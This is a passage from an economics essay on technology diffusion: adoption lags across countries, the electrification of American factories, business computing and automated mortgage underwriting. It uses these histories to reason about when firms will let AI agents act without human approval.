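Griliches found that almost no farmer planted all his corn land with hybrids the first time he tried them, so the share of farmers who used hybrids exceeded the share of corn land planted with them. Economists call the number of adopters the extensive margin and the amount each adopter uses the intensive margin. A wholesaler counts as an adopter whether its AI agent pays one trusted supplier or every supplier, so half of all firms could let agents make payments while agents paid only a small fraction of invoices.

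National statistics usually combine how widely a technology is used with how intensively it is used. A count of telephone lines, for example, rises both when new households get a phone and when offices add more lines. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when the data include intensity of use. Researchers therefore need another method to find out when a technology reached a country.

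Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, built one and applied it to 15 technologies in 166 countries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The idea is that a technology arrives as a stream of versions. The first few versions add a lot to what a country can do with it, and later ones add less, so use grows fast after arrival and then slows. After adjusting for national income, the logarithm of use in year *t* is roughly

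constant + *gt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T*),

where *T* is the year of adoption. The last term adds about *c*/(*t* − *T*) to growth each year, which is ten times as much two years after arrival as twenty years after. If growth in use is slowing sharply, the technology must have arrived recently. If growth is nearly steady, it arrived long ago. A low level of use only lowers the constant, so a country doesn't get a late date merely for owning few ships. Comin and Hobijn estimated *g* and *c* from American data, assumed that they hold everywhere, and then looked for the *T* that best fitted each other country.

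Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft estimates that steamships and motor ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Counting from an American steamboat patent of 1788, the American lag is 25 years. The adoption dates come from the bend in a fitted curve, so they may not match the year a steamship first sailed under a country's flag. In almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the method failed because it placed adoption more than ten years before the invention. The causes included noisy data, civil wars and decolonisation that disrupted the curve, and records that began long after the technology had arrived.

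Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies and found an average adoption lag of 42 years. In their analysis, a late arrival moves a country's adoption curve sideways, and lighter use moves it down. Over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in when technologies arrived but grew in how intensively they used the technologies.

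### The WIPO estimates

Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, wind and solar power, and electric cars. The average adoption lag was 41 years. Lags clearly shrank over time, by about 1.1% for each later year of invention. They report in the abstract that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure is harder to accept because only two technologies in the study date from after 2000, and their estimated lags are 7 years for 3G mobile networks and 2 years for 4G.

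Part of the speed-up comes from the choice of invention date. The study dates 3G from its public launch in Japan in 2001 and 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009. But it dates solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell and electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, which gives lags of 56 and 37 years respectively. The 3G and 4G lags leave out the years engineers spent developing and standardising the networks, so adoption looks quicker.

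Lags for recent technologies also look short because the data end in 2023 and leave out countries that adopt later, a problem statisticians call truncation. Suppose half of all countries adopt every technology after five years and the other half after forty. The true average lag is 22.5 years. But only the faster half would have adopted a 2009 invention by 2023, so its measured average would be five years, even though adoption had not sped up.

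The estimates for new technologies are also imprecise. To allow for error, Fink and colleagues accept estimated adoption dates up to ten years before the invention. That tolerance is small compared with the 117-year average lag of mechanical spindles, but it is five times the lag of 4G, and some of the accepted lags for 4G are negative. Only 57% of all estimates were usable, and for 2G networks only 23 out of 110.

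An adoption lag is the time a technology took to reach a country, and one early user might be enough to count as reaching it. Even a perfect estimate would therefore be little help in predicting what one firm will do. WIPO reports that the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. By that measure, the adoption lag of generative AI is close to zero, although most firms still require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. A wholesaler's decision to let an agent pay invoices depends on its own losses, staff and software, which the arrival of chatbots in its country does not determine.

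Cross-country lags are more useful for comparing technologies. In the WIPO study, technology alone explained 58% of the variation in lags, and country alone explained 28%. This is a reason to forecast each kind of permission separately. WIPO's report attributes much of the difference between technologies to infrastructure. Language models could use the existing internet, while electric cars needed charging stations.

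### Four technologies on one clock

To compare AI with earlier technologies, forecasters have to decide when each one began. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026), Esposito and Zhang date each technology from what they call the first usable product. For electricity that is the Niagara transmission line of 1896, for the personal computer the first mass-market machines of 1977, and for the internet its commercial opening in 1995. For AI it is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in February 2019.

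Measured in years since each technology's start, AI adoption looks fast but not unprecedented. In the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2, 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their job. The internet reached 42% about six years after its start. Computers reached 25% after seven years and 46% after sixteen. Electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara Falls power plant opened. That figure measures horsepower while the others measure people, so the comparison with electricity is the least certain.

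The paper also names an earlier breakthrough and a later mass standard for some of the technologies. For computers these are the microprocessor of 1971 and the IBM PC of 1981. For AI they are AlexNet, an image-recognition program of 2012, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Restarting the clock at each event changes the comparison a good deal:

| Clock starts at | Computers: years to 46% of workers | Generative AI: years to 45% of workers | How many times as long computers took |
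|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 22 | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| First usable product | 16 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Mass standard | 12 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

GPT-2's release is the most debatable of these starting dates. People bought and used the computers of 1977, but hardly anyone used GPT-2 for work. If ChatGPT is the better counterpart, AI took three and a half years to reach roughly the level of adoption that the internet reached in six. Fink and colleagues date the internet from 1983, electricity from 1882 and the personal computer from 1973. By their date, the internet took 18 years to reach 42% of workers.

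The choice of starting stage affects a forecast less than it affects a comparison of speeds, as long as both technologies are timed from the same stage. If AI had followed the computer's timetable, it would reach 46% of workers in 2034 or 2035, whichever of the three stages is used. Mixing stages shifts the date by about ten years. The computer took 12 years from its mass standard to reach 46% of workers, and adding those years to AI's breakthrough in 2012 gives 2024. It took 22 years from its breakthrough, and adding those to ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives 2044.

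The right starting point is harder to find for permissions. For paying invoices, it is the date a firm first let an agent do it, which no one recorded. Like the official surveys, the lag measure also tracks use rather than authority.

### The unknown ceiling

Suppose a reliable survey finds that 10% of large companies let agents pay small invoices, and that two years later the share is 20%. If all of them will eventually do so, the ratio of adopters to those still to come has gone from 10:90 to 20:80. On a logistic curve, that ratio keeps multiplying by 2.25 every two years, so half of large companies will have granted the permission about 5.4 years after the first survey. If the share will level off at a ceiling of 60%, it will reach 50% about seven years after the first survey. If the ceiling is 40%, the share had already reached half its ceiling at the second survey, and it will never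 reach 50%.

| Years after first reading | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| 4 | 36% | 33% | 30% |
| 6 | 56% | 45% | 36% |
| 10 | 86% | 57% | 40% |

All three curves pass exactly through both readings, so we can't choose between them from the data. A third survey a year later wouldn't help much, because the three forecasts for that date are only two points apart. With the nine-point margin of error of the August 2026 survey, even a reading after four years couldn't distinguish a ceiling of 100% from one of 40%. Small errors in the readings change the forecast even if the ceiling is known. With a ceiling of 100%, a second reading of 18% moves the halfway date from 5.4 years to 6.5, and one of 22% moves it to 4.7.

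Adoption ceilings are easier to estimate for past technologies. Griliches had more than twenty years of data and chose each ceiling by hand to fit them. He still warned that better hybrids or changes in the corn market would move the ceilings, and Dixon's *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (1980) used newer data and better techniques to re-estimate how fast hybrids had spread. Mansfield could set the ceiling at 100% because every firm in the sample eventually adopted.

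A forecaster of permissions has to estimate the ceiling from something other than the curve, such as the reasons firms give for holding back. In August, 42% of agent-using firms expected to keep human approval. If they follow through, the ceiling for unreviewed production changes is about 58% of such firms for now. But July's answers would have put it at 80%, so firms' intentions are also an unreliable basis for estimating the ceiling.

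### The missing failures

This literature almost never includes technologies whose adoption levelled off near zero. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, and all twelve of Mansfield's innovations reached every firm in his sample. Averages from such studies measure how long adoption took for technologies that succeeded, so a forecaster who applies them to a new permission for AI agents assumes it will succeed.

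Accounting for permissions that never become routine can change a forecast substantially. Suppose one in three permissions never becomes routine, and half of the rest do so within ten years. The chance that a given permission is routine within ten years is then one in three. If we counted only the eventual successes, it would be one in two. The chance reaches one in two only when three-quarters of the eventual successes have become routine, which may take many more years. The failure rate is hard to find. Hall mentions a collection of innovations that people tried and rejected, but a list of examples doesn't show how many others were rejected.

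## Electric motors in American factories

An average lag doesn't show what people did during the delay, but economic historians have worked this out in some detail for electric motors. An American factory first ran machinery with one in about 1883, but motors did not supply half of the power capacity for factory machines until about 1918. They worked well enough for most of that time but brought little benefit until owners rebuilt their factories around them.

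### Four ways to drive a machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineering journals of the time to trace how power reached the machines. In the 1880s, a typical factory had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned steel shafts about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, so the machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

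The first factories to electrify replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, two motors in the basement drove 1,700 looms through the old shafts. The change needed little rebuilding and brought modest gains, mainly steadier power and the ability to generate it elsewhere, in this case at a dam upriver. Small workshops often saved money because small steam engines wasted fuel. Large plants usually did not, since their engines were fairly efficient and large amounts of electricity were expensive or unavailable. A Maine shoe factory still turned its shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

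In the early 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, a system called group drive. General Electric used 43 motors in about 40 shops at its works in Schenectady, New York. Owners who chose group drive had to break up the shafting and move the machines, and several put up new buildings. In return they could run one shop without turning the shafts in all the others, and put related operations side by side. Fire could no longer spread through the belt holes in the floors, so many owners paid lower insurance premiums. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so this saved less than 1% of the total.

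The last system, unit drive, gave every machine its own motor. It usually cost more to install than group drive because total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large. Each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, while a group's motor only had to meet the group's average demand plus a margin. Toolmakers also had to redesign their products, which in 1901 were still generally built for belt drive. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their range to motor drive.

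Unit drive let a factory arrange its machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the rest. Removing the overhead belts made room for travelling cranes and better lighting. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These firms had already chosen electric drive and were describing it to other engineers, so the reports probably overstate the gains. Even so, gains anywhere near that size would be much larger than the saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors "even if they required several times the power" of shafts and belts.

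### The curve and the productivity figures

Steam engines still provided about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1900. Electric motors had overtaken them by 1920 and reached about 78% in 1929. Devine sets this beside output per man-hour in manufacturing, which grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. His index also allows a comparison decade by decade:

| Year | Electric share of drive capacity | Output per man-hour (1879 = 100) | Yearly growth over the previous ten years |
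|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 1.4% |
| 1909 | About 25% | 167 | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 5.6% |

By 1919 more than half of the capacity was electric, yet output per man-hour was growing no faster than in the 1890s. Growth then jumped for a decade before falling back to about 2% a year between 1929 and 1953, so the 1920s raised the 3.1% average considerably. Devine's explanation is that unit drive became the usual system only after the First World War.

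That explanation is plausible, but nobody collected comprehensive figures on which factories used unit drive. Devine infers its timing from debates among engineers, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities. The electric share is also an awkward measure of progress because it counts horsepower rather than machines. Suppose a factory drives half its machines with a 10-horsepower steam engine and half with a 10-horsepower motor. If it replaces that motor with individual motors totalling 60 horsepower, its electric share rises from 50% to 86%, although steam still drives half the machines. Some of the rise in the 1920s must have come from such replacements. But Devine's totals also imply that non-electric capacity shrank by about 30% during the decade, so many factories were giving up steam and water power.

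David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the 1920s, which suggests that the industries shared common causes. They name two, electrification and a sharp rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended. According to estimates cited by Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, electricity accounted for a quarter to a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing output relative to labour and capital together, so at least half of that growth would have come from something else.

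Countries that electrified later provide a rough test. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, estimate that Britain, Germany and Japan were 10 to 15 years behind the United States by the mid-1920s. Productivity growth in Britain and Japan also sped up later, mostly in the 1930s. Germany's did not rise above its pre-war pace, which the paper attributes to the effects of war, hyperinflation and economic controls. It concludes that electrification may have been necessary for the speed-up but was not sufficient. The paper also disputes that American productivity growth changed abruptly in 1919. After separating the trend from the business cycle, it finds that growth began to accelerate around 1906 and that part of the 1920s boom was cyclical.

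### Why factories waited

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made the case famous by comparing electric power with the computer. *Computer And Dynamo* (David, 1989) and a much-cited 1990 article argue that a major new technology can take decades to raise productivity. According to David and Wright, the most important reason for the delay is that the old factories still worked.

An established firm can be right to keep its steam-driven factory even when every new firm is right to build an electric one. Suppose a steam factory costs $100,000 a year to run, and an electric one making the same goods would cost $85,000. The electric factory costs $200,000 to build, which adds $20,000 a year in interest and wear. An owner who replaces a sound steam factory therefore loses $5,000 a year. Someone starting a business has to pay for a building in either case and will choose the electric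 one.

Higher wages can make replacement worthwhile even if the motor doesn't improve. If the whole $15,000 saving is labour and wages rise by half, the saving becomes $22,500 and replacement pays. David and Wright report that industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. As with the tractor, the adoption curve alone did not show the effect of wages.

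Steam was also cheap for a factory that already had an engine. Before the First World War, a manufacturer who wanted motors often had to build a power station too. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity generated on site. Utilities then built larger stations and connected their networks, and their rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17. By 1919, 57% of motor capacity ran on purchased electricity.

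Many owners also didn't know how to use motors well. David stresses that few factory architects and engineers had experience with the new designs. Buildings designed for shafts often had several floors to keep machines close to the engine, while unit drive worked best on a single floor with materials moving in a line. The Detroit Edison Company, a utility, tried to help owners who lacked this knowledge by lending them motors from 1905 and doing the engineering and installation for free. Even in 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it was hard to choose between group drive and unit drive without knowing all of a plant's operating conditions.

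### The North Carolina mills

National averages don't show which factories waited, and the individual census records from these years no longer exist, so Damron used North Carolina labour department reports on 714 cotton mills from 1905 to 1926. Over those years, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%, while the share using steam fell from 82% to 17%.

Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% compared with those that did not. Damron compares each mill with its own earlier record, so the gain doesn't just reflect electrified mills having been better run all along. It could still reflect other improvements that owners made when they electrified. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Those that kept steam or water alongside electricity produced only about 1% more, which is too small a difference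 to distinguish from zero. This fits David's view that partial conversion brings little. But here Damron compares different mills, and the better-run ones may have been those that converted fully.

Damron also tries to find where the gain came from. Electrified mills had more horsepower and more spindles per worker, but this explains little of the increase. They were no more likely to run night shifts, and their cloth was not clearly better. Damron concludes that the mills must have rearranged their machines to move material through more efficiently. The reports don't describe layouts, so Damron infers this by ruling out the alternatives.

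As David's argument predicts, the great majority of new mills after 1915 opened with electricity. Only 19 of the 136 that entered after 1919 did without it, and three of those had bought an existing factory. Among older mills, those running only on steam were about 8 percentage points more likely to electrify by the next report than those running only on water. Water power cost almost nothing once the wheel was in place, and it seems to have discouraged North Carolina owners from electrifying more than cheap steam did.

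Some owners may have wanted motors but had nowhere to buy power. In Damron's data on other industries, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 km away. Factories between 30 and 70 km away had no such advantage, which suggests that power lines seldom reached that far. Utilities may also have built near existing industry, which would exaggerate the effect of distance. Five of the 19 late mills without electricity were in towns where no other mill had it.

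The evidence that finance held factories back is weaker. In 1915, factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those owned by individuals. But the gap falls to 9 points within the same industry, and to 3 points after allowing for capital invested. Corporations could probably raise money more easily, but as Damron acknowledges, a firm may also have incorporated because it was planning a large investment. He also couldn't observe what electrification cost each mill, so the study can't show whether the mills that waited were making a mistake.

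### From motors to permissions

A wholesaler that adds an AI agent to its existing payment process is like a factory that used a new motor to turn its old shafts. The agent drafts payments, the clerk releases them one by one, and the firm saves some typing. To gain more, the firm might need a clean list of suppliers, purchase orders that software can read, and payment limits that the bank enforces. Economists call this complementary investment, meaning the spending on training, redesign and software that a new technology needs before it becomes profitable.

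The factories' timetable probably overstates how long such changes take, since the wholesaler has no building to abandon. But companies still have to decide whether to replace accounting software that works. If that matters as much as it did in the mills, new companies would let agents pay invoices earlier than old ones, and a survey limited to large established companies would miss the first signs. David also describes the transition as contingent and path-dependent, meaning that it depended on earlier choices and particular circumstances, such as the date of America's immigration laws. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the 35 years from first use to half of capacity will apply to agents.

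The larger difference is that a motor makes no decisions. A mill owner chose what to weave and when to start the looms, so no foreman had to approve a motor's decisions. People also noticed a failed motor at once because it stopped a machine, but they may not notice when an agent pays a forger. The 35 years therefore include time for owners to learn what motors were good for, but no time for learning whether to trust a motor's judgement.

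For agents, that second kind of learning could add to the delay, or it could happen during the rebuilding. A wholesaler, for example, can tidy its supplier records while its clerk still checks every payment the agent drafts.

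## Business computing and the reorganisation of firms

Paul David compared factory motors with computers because, by the late 1980s, American firms had been buying computers for more than thirty years, yet productivity was growing more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. Later research on individual firms tested his explanation for the delay. Unlike motors, business software was also given authority to make decisions, as when the American mortgage industry began letting it approve loans in the 1990s.

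### From payroll to company-wide software

General Electric began running a payroll on a computer in 1954, at its appliance works in Louisville, Kentucky. Most early business computers did similar record-keeping in a central department, and most employees never used one. Personal computers made them available to far more employees, and by 1993 nearly half of American workers used a computer at work.

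Companies then began to connect their records. In 1992 the German firm SAP released R/3, one of the best-known systems for running a whole company from a single database. When a salesperson enters an order, warehouse staff see the stock fall and the accounts department sees the money due. Much of the work of installing such a system is reorganisation, because the firm has to agree on one list of customers, one set of product codes and one way of approving a purchase.

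Factories have used newer kinds of software much less. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed a mandatory Census Bureau survey of manufacturing plants. In 2021, 91% of plants stored some information digitally and nearly 65% used statistical software to predict things like sales or equipment failures, but only about 23% used any form of AI.

### The productivity paradox

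In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8% a year between 1948 and 1973, but by only about 1.5% a year over the next two decades. This puzzle became known as the productivity paradox.

Computers' small share of business capital partly explains why they had so little effect on national productivity figures at first. Two Federal Reserve economists, Oliner and Sichel, calculated in 1994 that the share was only about 2%, so even very profitable computers could not have moved the figures much. Productivity growth rose to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, when firms were investing far more in computers. But the national figures couldn't show why some firms gained so much more than others.

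*Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) compared the computers owned by about 300 large American firms with how those firms organised work. Firms with more computers tended to have more self-managing teams, leave more decisions to front-line staff and employ more educated workers. Computers were associated with larger productivity gains in firms that had made these other changes. The evidence on work organisation came from a survey in the mid-1990s, so it can't show which change came first, and well-run firms may be more likely to make all of them.

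Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, compared growth in computer stock with growth in output at 527 large firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about what they cost. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. Measurement error could explain some of the increase, since errors in counting a firm's computers distort one-year changes more than seven-year ones. But the increase is also what we would expect if firms spent years retraining people and redesigning work before getting the full benefit of their computers.

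### The productivity J-curve

Accountants record the price of a computer, but they rarely record the months that staff spend changing how they work. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how this distorts productivity figures. The figures understate productivity while firms are making the unrecorded investment and overstate its growth when the investment pays off, so measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

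Suppose the wholesaler has 20 staff who process 100,000 orders a year. It buys an AI agent, and two of the staff spend the next two years cleaning up supplier records and rewriting procedures full time.

| Year | Staff on orders | Staff on redesign | Orders processed | Measured orders per employee | Orders per employee, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
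| 1 | 18 | 2 | 90,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 90,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 112,000 | 5,600 | 5,600 |

The last column values a year of redesign at the 5,000 orders that the employee would otherwise have processed. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 24%, while productivity including the redesign work stays level and then rises by 12%. Not all of that 12% is a gain in efficiency. The redesign used labour that could have processed 20,000 orders, and if the firm needs a return of 10% a year on that investment, 2,000 of the 12,000 extra orders are needed to provide it.

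Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure, after counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. They inferred that investment partly from stock prices, so the estimate depends on investors having valued firms correctly.

The J-curve is convenient for anyone selling a new technology because it fits early losses as well as later gains. A firm in year 2 of the table can't tell from its own figures whether it is investing or wasting money. To test the theory, researchers have to follow firms long enough to see whether those that lost output early did better later.

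### Software that approved mortgages

In the early 1990s an American mortgage application went to an underwriter, who checked it against a set of limits. Monthly debt payments, for example, were normally supposed to stay below 36% of the borrower's income. Most lenders followed the guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. When interest rates fell and homeowners rushed to refinance, lenders could not hire underwriters fast enough.

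The first attempts to automate mortgage underwriting tried to copy human underwriters. Countrywide, a large lender, began building such a system in 1991 and put it into use in 1993. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, explain that this approach failed because underwriters used judgement on borderline cases and couldn't describe it as a series of steps, although the written limits were easy to program. Their judgement may also have been unreliable, because mortgage defaults are rare and one person sees too few of them to learn which applications go wrong.

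Freddie Mac instead estimated the risk of default from records of past loans. It found that borrowers with credit scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660, while the ratio of debt payments to income, which underwriters took seriously, predicted little. It turned these findings into a one-page worksheet that added up points for risk and passed any loan with 15 or fewer. Foote and colleagues work through two loans, each for 90% of the home's value. The first borrower owes more than half of income in debt payments, which adds 30 points, but has an excellent credit score, which subtracts 16, for a total of 14. The second has a credit score of 640 and low debts, and gets 17 points. Only the first loan passes, whereas the 36% rule alone would have passed only the second.

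Freddie Mac then built the same kind of model into software called Loan Prospector. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) dates the software's pilot with lenders to early 1994 and its public release to 1995. Fannie Mae also released its own system, Desktop Underwriter, in 1995, but the first versions mostly automated the existing manual rules.

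For most ordinary loans, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution". After an "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis, though its quality-control staff could still examine loans it had bought. That is action within limits, reviewed afterwards (level 3). After a "caution", a person had to underwrite the loan by hand, so the software only advised (level 1). Freddie Mac had given the program authority to approve loans but not to reject them. At Cigna, by contrast, software controlled the refusals, according to ProPublica.

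Incentives also helped. Freddie Mac would own the loan and lose money if its model was wrong. Feldman (1996) noted in *Mortgage Automation Threat*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that both companies waived some of the financial commitments they normally required from lenders if their software had approved the loan. A lender could therefore reduce its risk by letting the software decide.

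### The contest with human underwriters

Freddie Mac had an unusual chance to compare its model with human underwriters after it bought about 1,000 loans from a major lender under a programme for lower-income buyers. Its quality-control staff concluded that the loans fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours and judged about half to be good enough. Human underwriters then took six months to review all 1,000 and also approved about half, but they approved different loans.

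Freddie Mac followed the loans for three years. Loans that had failed the worksheet had almost three times the foreclosure rate of those that had passed, and nine times the rate of payments at least 30 days late. The loans the underwriters had rejected did about as well as the loans they had approved, and the analyst who described the contest wrote that the underwriters' ratings were "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

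Freddie Mac staff later ran two versions of Loan Prospector on the same group of loans. In the figures that Foote and colleagues reproduce, a relative delinquency rate of 1 means that borrowers fell 90 days behind as often as the whole group did:

| Who judged the loans | Share accepted | Relative delinquency of accepted loans |
|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | About 0.2 |
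| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | Over 87% | 0.70 |

The 1995 version was slightly stricter than the underwriters and far better at picking loans that would be repaid. The 2000 version accepted most of the loans that the underwriters had rejected, yet the loans it accepted still defaulted less often than theirs. The table implies that the roughly 13% of loans it rejected defaulted at about three times the average rate.

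The contest had limits. Freddie Mac's own staff ran it, and the original lender's underwriters had approved every loan, so the contest couldn't test how well either side would have judged the applications the lender refused. The loans also came from a programme with relaxed rules, where ordinary experience may have helped underwriters less. The 2000 version may also have learned from defaults on similar loans made in the same years. These limits would not excuse a group of reviewers who did no better than chance.

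Freddie Mac could make the comparison by having the software judge old loans and then looking up what happened to them, because each loan had a clear outcome within a few years. As it gained confidence, it let the software approve a wider range of loans without changing the software's level of authority. Some early approvals went to borrowers whose debt payments took up 72% of their income, twice the manual limit, though these borrowers usually had strong credit or large savings.

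### How long it took to become routine

Feldman reported several predictions from 1996. A stock analyst expected the two companies' systems to review more than half of the country's mortgage applications by 1998, and Freddie Mac expected its system to handle half of the mortgages it financed by 1997. Freddie Mac also expected use to level off eventually at 80 to 85%. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan collected the figures for what happened:

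| Date | Use of the two systems |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Public release |
| First half of 1997 | Less than a quarter of eligible loans |
| 1998 | A sharp rise during a refinancing boom |
| 2000 | 56% of the loans each company bought |
| 2001 | Just over 60% |
| 2023 | About two-thirds of all new US mortgages |

By the half-of-users standard, use therefore became routine around 1999 or 2000, four or five years after release and about two years later than forecast. The figures are a little low because both companies let some large lenders use their own software. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) estimates that about two-thirds of home mortgages went through any automated system in 2002. The later figures count different things, but they suggest use levelled off well short of 100% and stayed there for two decades.

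Lenders were slow to adopt the systems for practical reasons. One lender said in 1997 that it loved Loan Prospector but that the system was "still not cost-effective". In late 1995 an approval cost a lender about $400, and lenders also had to pay for new equipment and training. The systems used their own data formats and didn't connect well to the software lenders already had. Neither company would accept the other's approvals, so a lender that sold to both had to pay for both systems or choose one.

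Claims that the software saved money need to be weighed against these complaints. According to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*, Freddie Mac said in the 1990s that its system cut closing costs by $300 to $650 a loan. In 2002, Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* reported a Fannie Mae study in which lenders that ran the software at the point of sale saved about $1,300 a loan. Both figures came from companies that sold the software.

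Those lenders had changed who did the work. American Banker's *Automated Underwriting Makes it Possible to Increase Origination Volume* describes how GMAC Mortgage first gave the software to the underwriters and processors in its offices. It then planned to move Desktop Underwriter to the loan officers who met customers, so that they could approve a loan in the customer's living room. The first arrangement was like a factory using a new motor to turn its old shafts. Fannie Mae's goal was to cut processing from eight weeks to five days, according to *Desktop Underwriter* (McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, 1997). Between 1994 and 1996, the first users of the two systems saved only three or four days per approved loan.

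The 1998 refinancing boom seems to have done more for the adoption of Loan Prospector, an automated underwriting system, than any new version of the software did. Lenders had more applications than their underwriters could handle, and the software could take the overflow. Mortgage Daily's *9.5 Million Loans Underwritten by Loan Prospector in 2003* gives the system's volume as 38,248 loans in 1995 and 2.07 million in 1998. To forecast that growth in 1996, someone would have needed to predict interest rates as well as improvements in the software.

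The speed of adoption matters in a dispute about the housing boom. Foote and colleagues argue that automated underwriting had little effect on house prices, partly because prices didn't jump when the systems arrived. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that this assumes lenders adopted at once. They compare the first users of Loan Prospector, which had new rules, with the first users of Desktop Underwriter, which automated the old ones. Loan Prospector's users increased their lending at high loan-to-income ratios by about 10%, and prices rose more in the areas where those lenders had more business. House prices in different places also began to move together more closely, because many lenders now followed the same rules. A mistake in a shared model affects the whole market rather than the few hundred loans one underwriter judges.

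### Early losses in American manufacturing

McElheran and colleagues tested whether the J-curve also appears with AI, using the 2021 survey of plants and a separate set of about 55,000 manufacturing firms. Their data predate ChatGPT, so they cover software such as machine vision for quality control, not agents. At first, plants with AI use one standard deviation higher produced 1.33% less output from the same labour, capital and other inputs.

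Better-run plants may adopt AI sooner, which would hide some of the productivity loss from adoption. McElheran and colleagues therefore compared plants that did and didn't report a lack of AI expertise, assuming that this expertise affects productivity only through AI use. They estimated a loss of about 44%. They say this figure applies to plants whose decision to adopt depended on having the expertise, not to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted anyway. It is too large to use as a general forecast. But plants with AI experts are probably well run in other ways too, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

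The plants' inventories of half-finished goods grew, and they bought more robots and cut staff. McElheran and colleagues take this as evidence of real disruption, beyond the hidden investment in the wholesaler example. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked before, such as structured ways of tracking production problems. Firms that had adopted AI early later grew faster. Between 2017 and 2021, younger plants with one standard deviation more AI use had about 2% higher growth in output per worker. These estimates exclude firms that closed, so they overstate what a typical adopter could expect.

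In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, 80% of those who use AI at work thought it made them more productive. Only 37% said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of large companies expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller companies doing so stayed at 22%.

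The flat 37% is consistent with the early part of a J-curve, but also with a technology that saves people time without helping the firm. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its effect significant. Their companies were more likely to have redesigned work around AI instead of adding it to existing steps. That matches the history of computers, though profitable companies can also better afford a redesign.

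### What firms must change before agents can act

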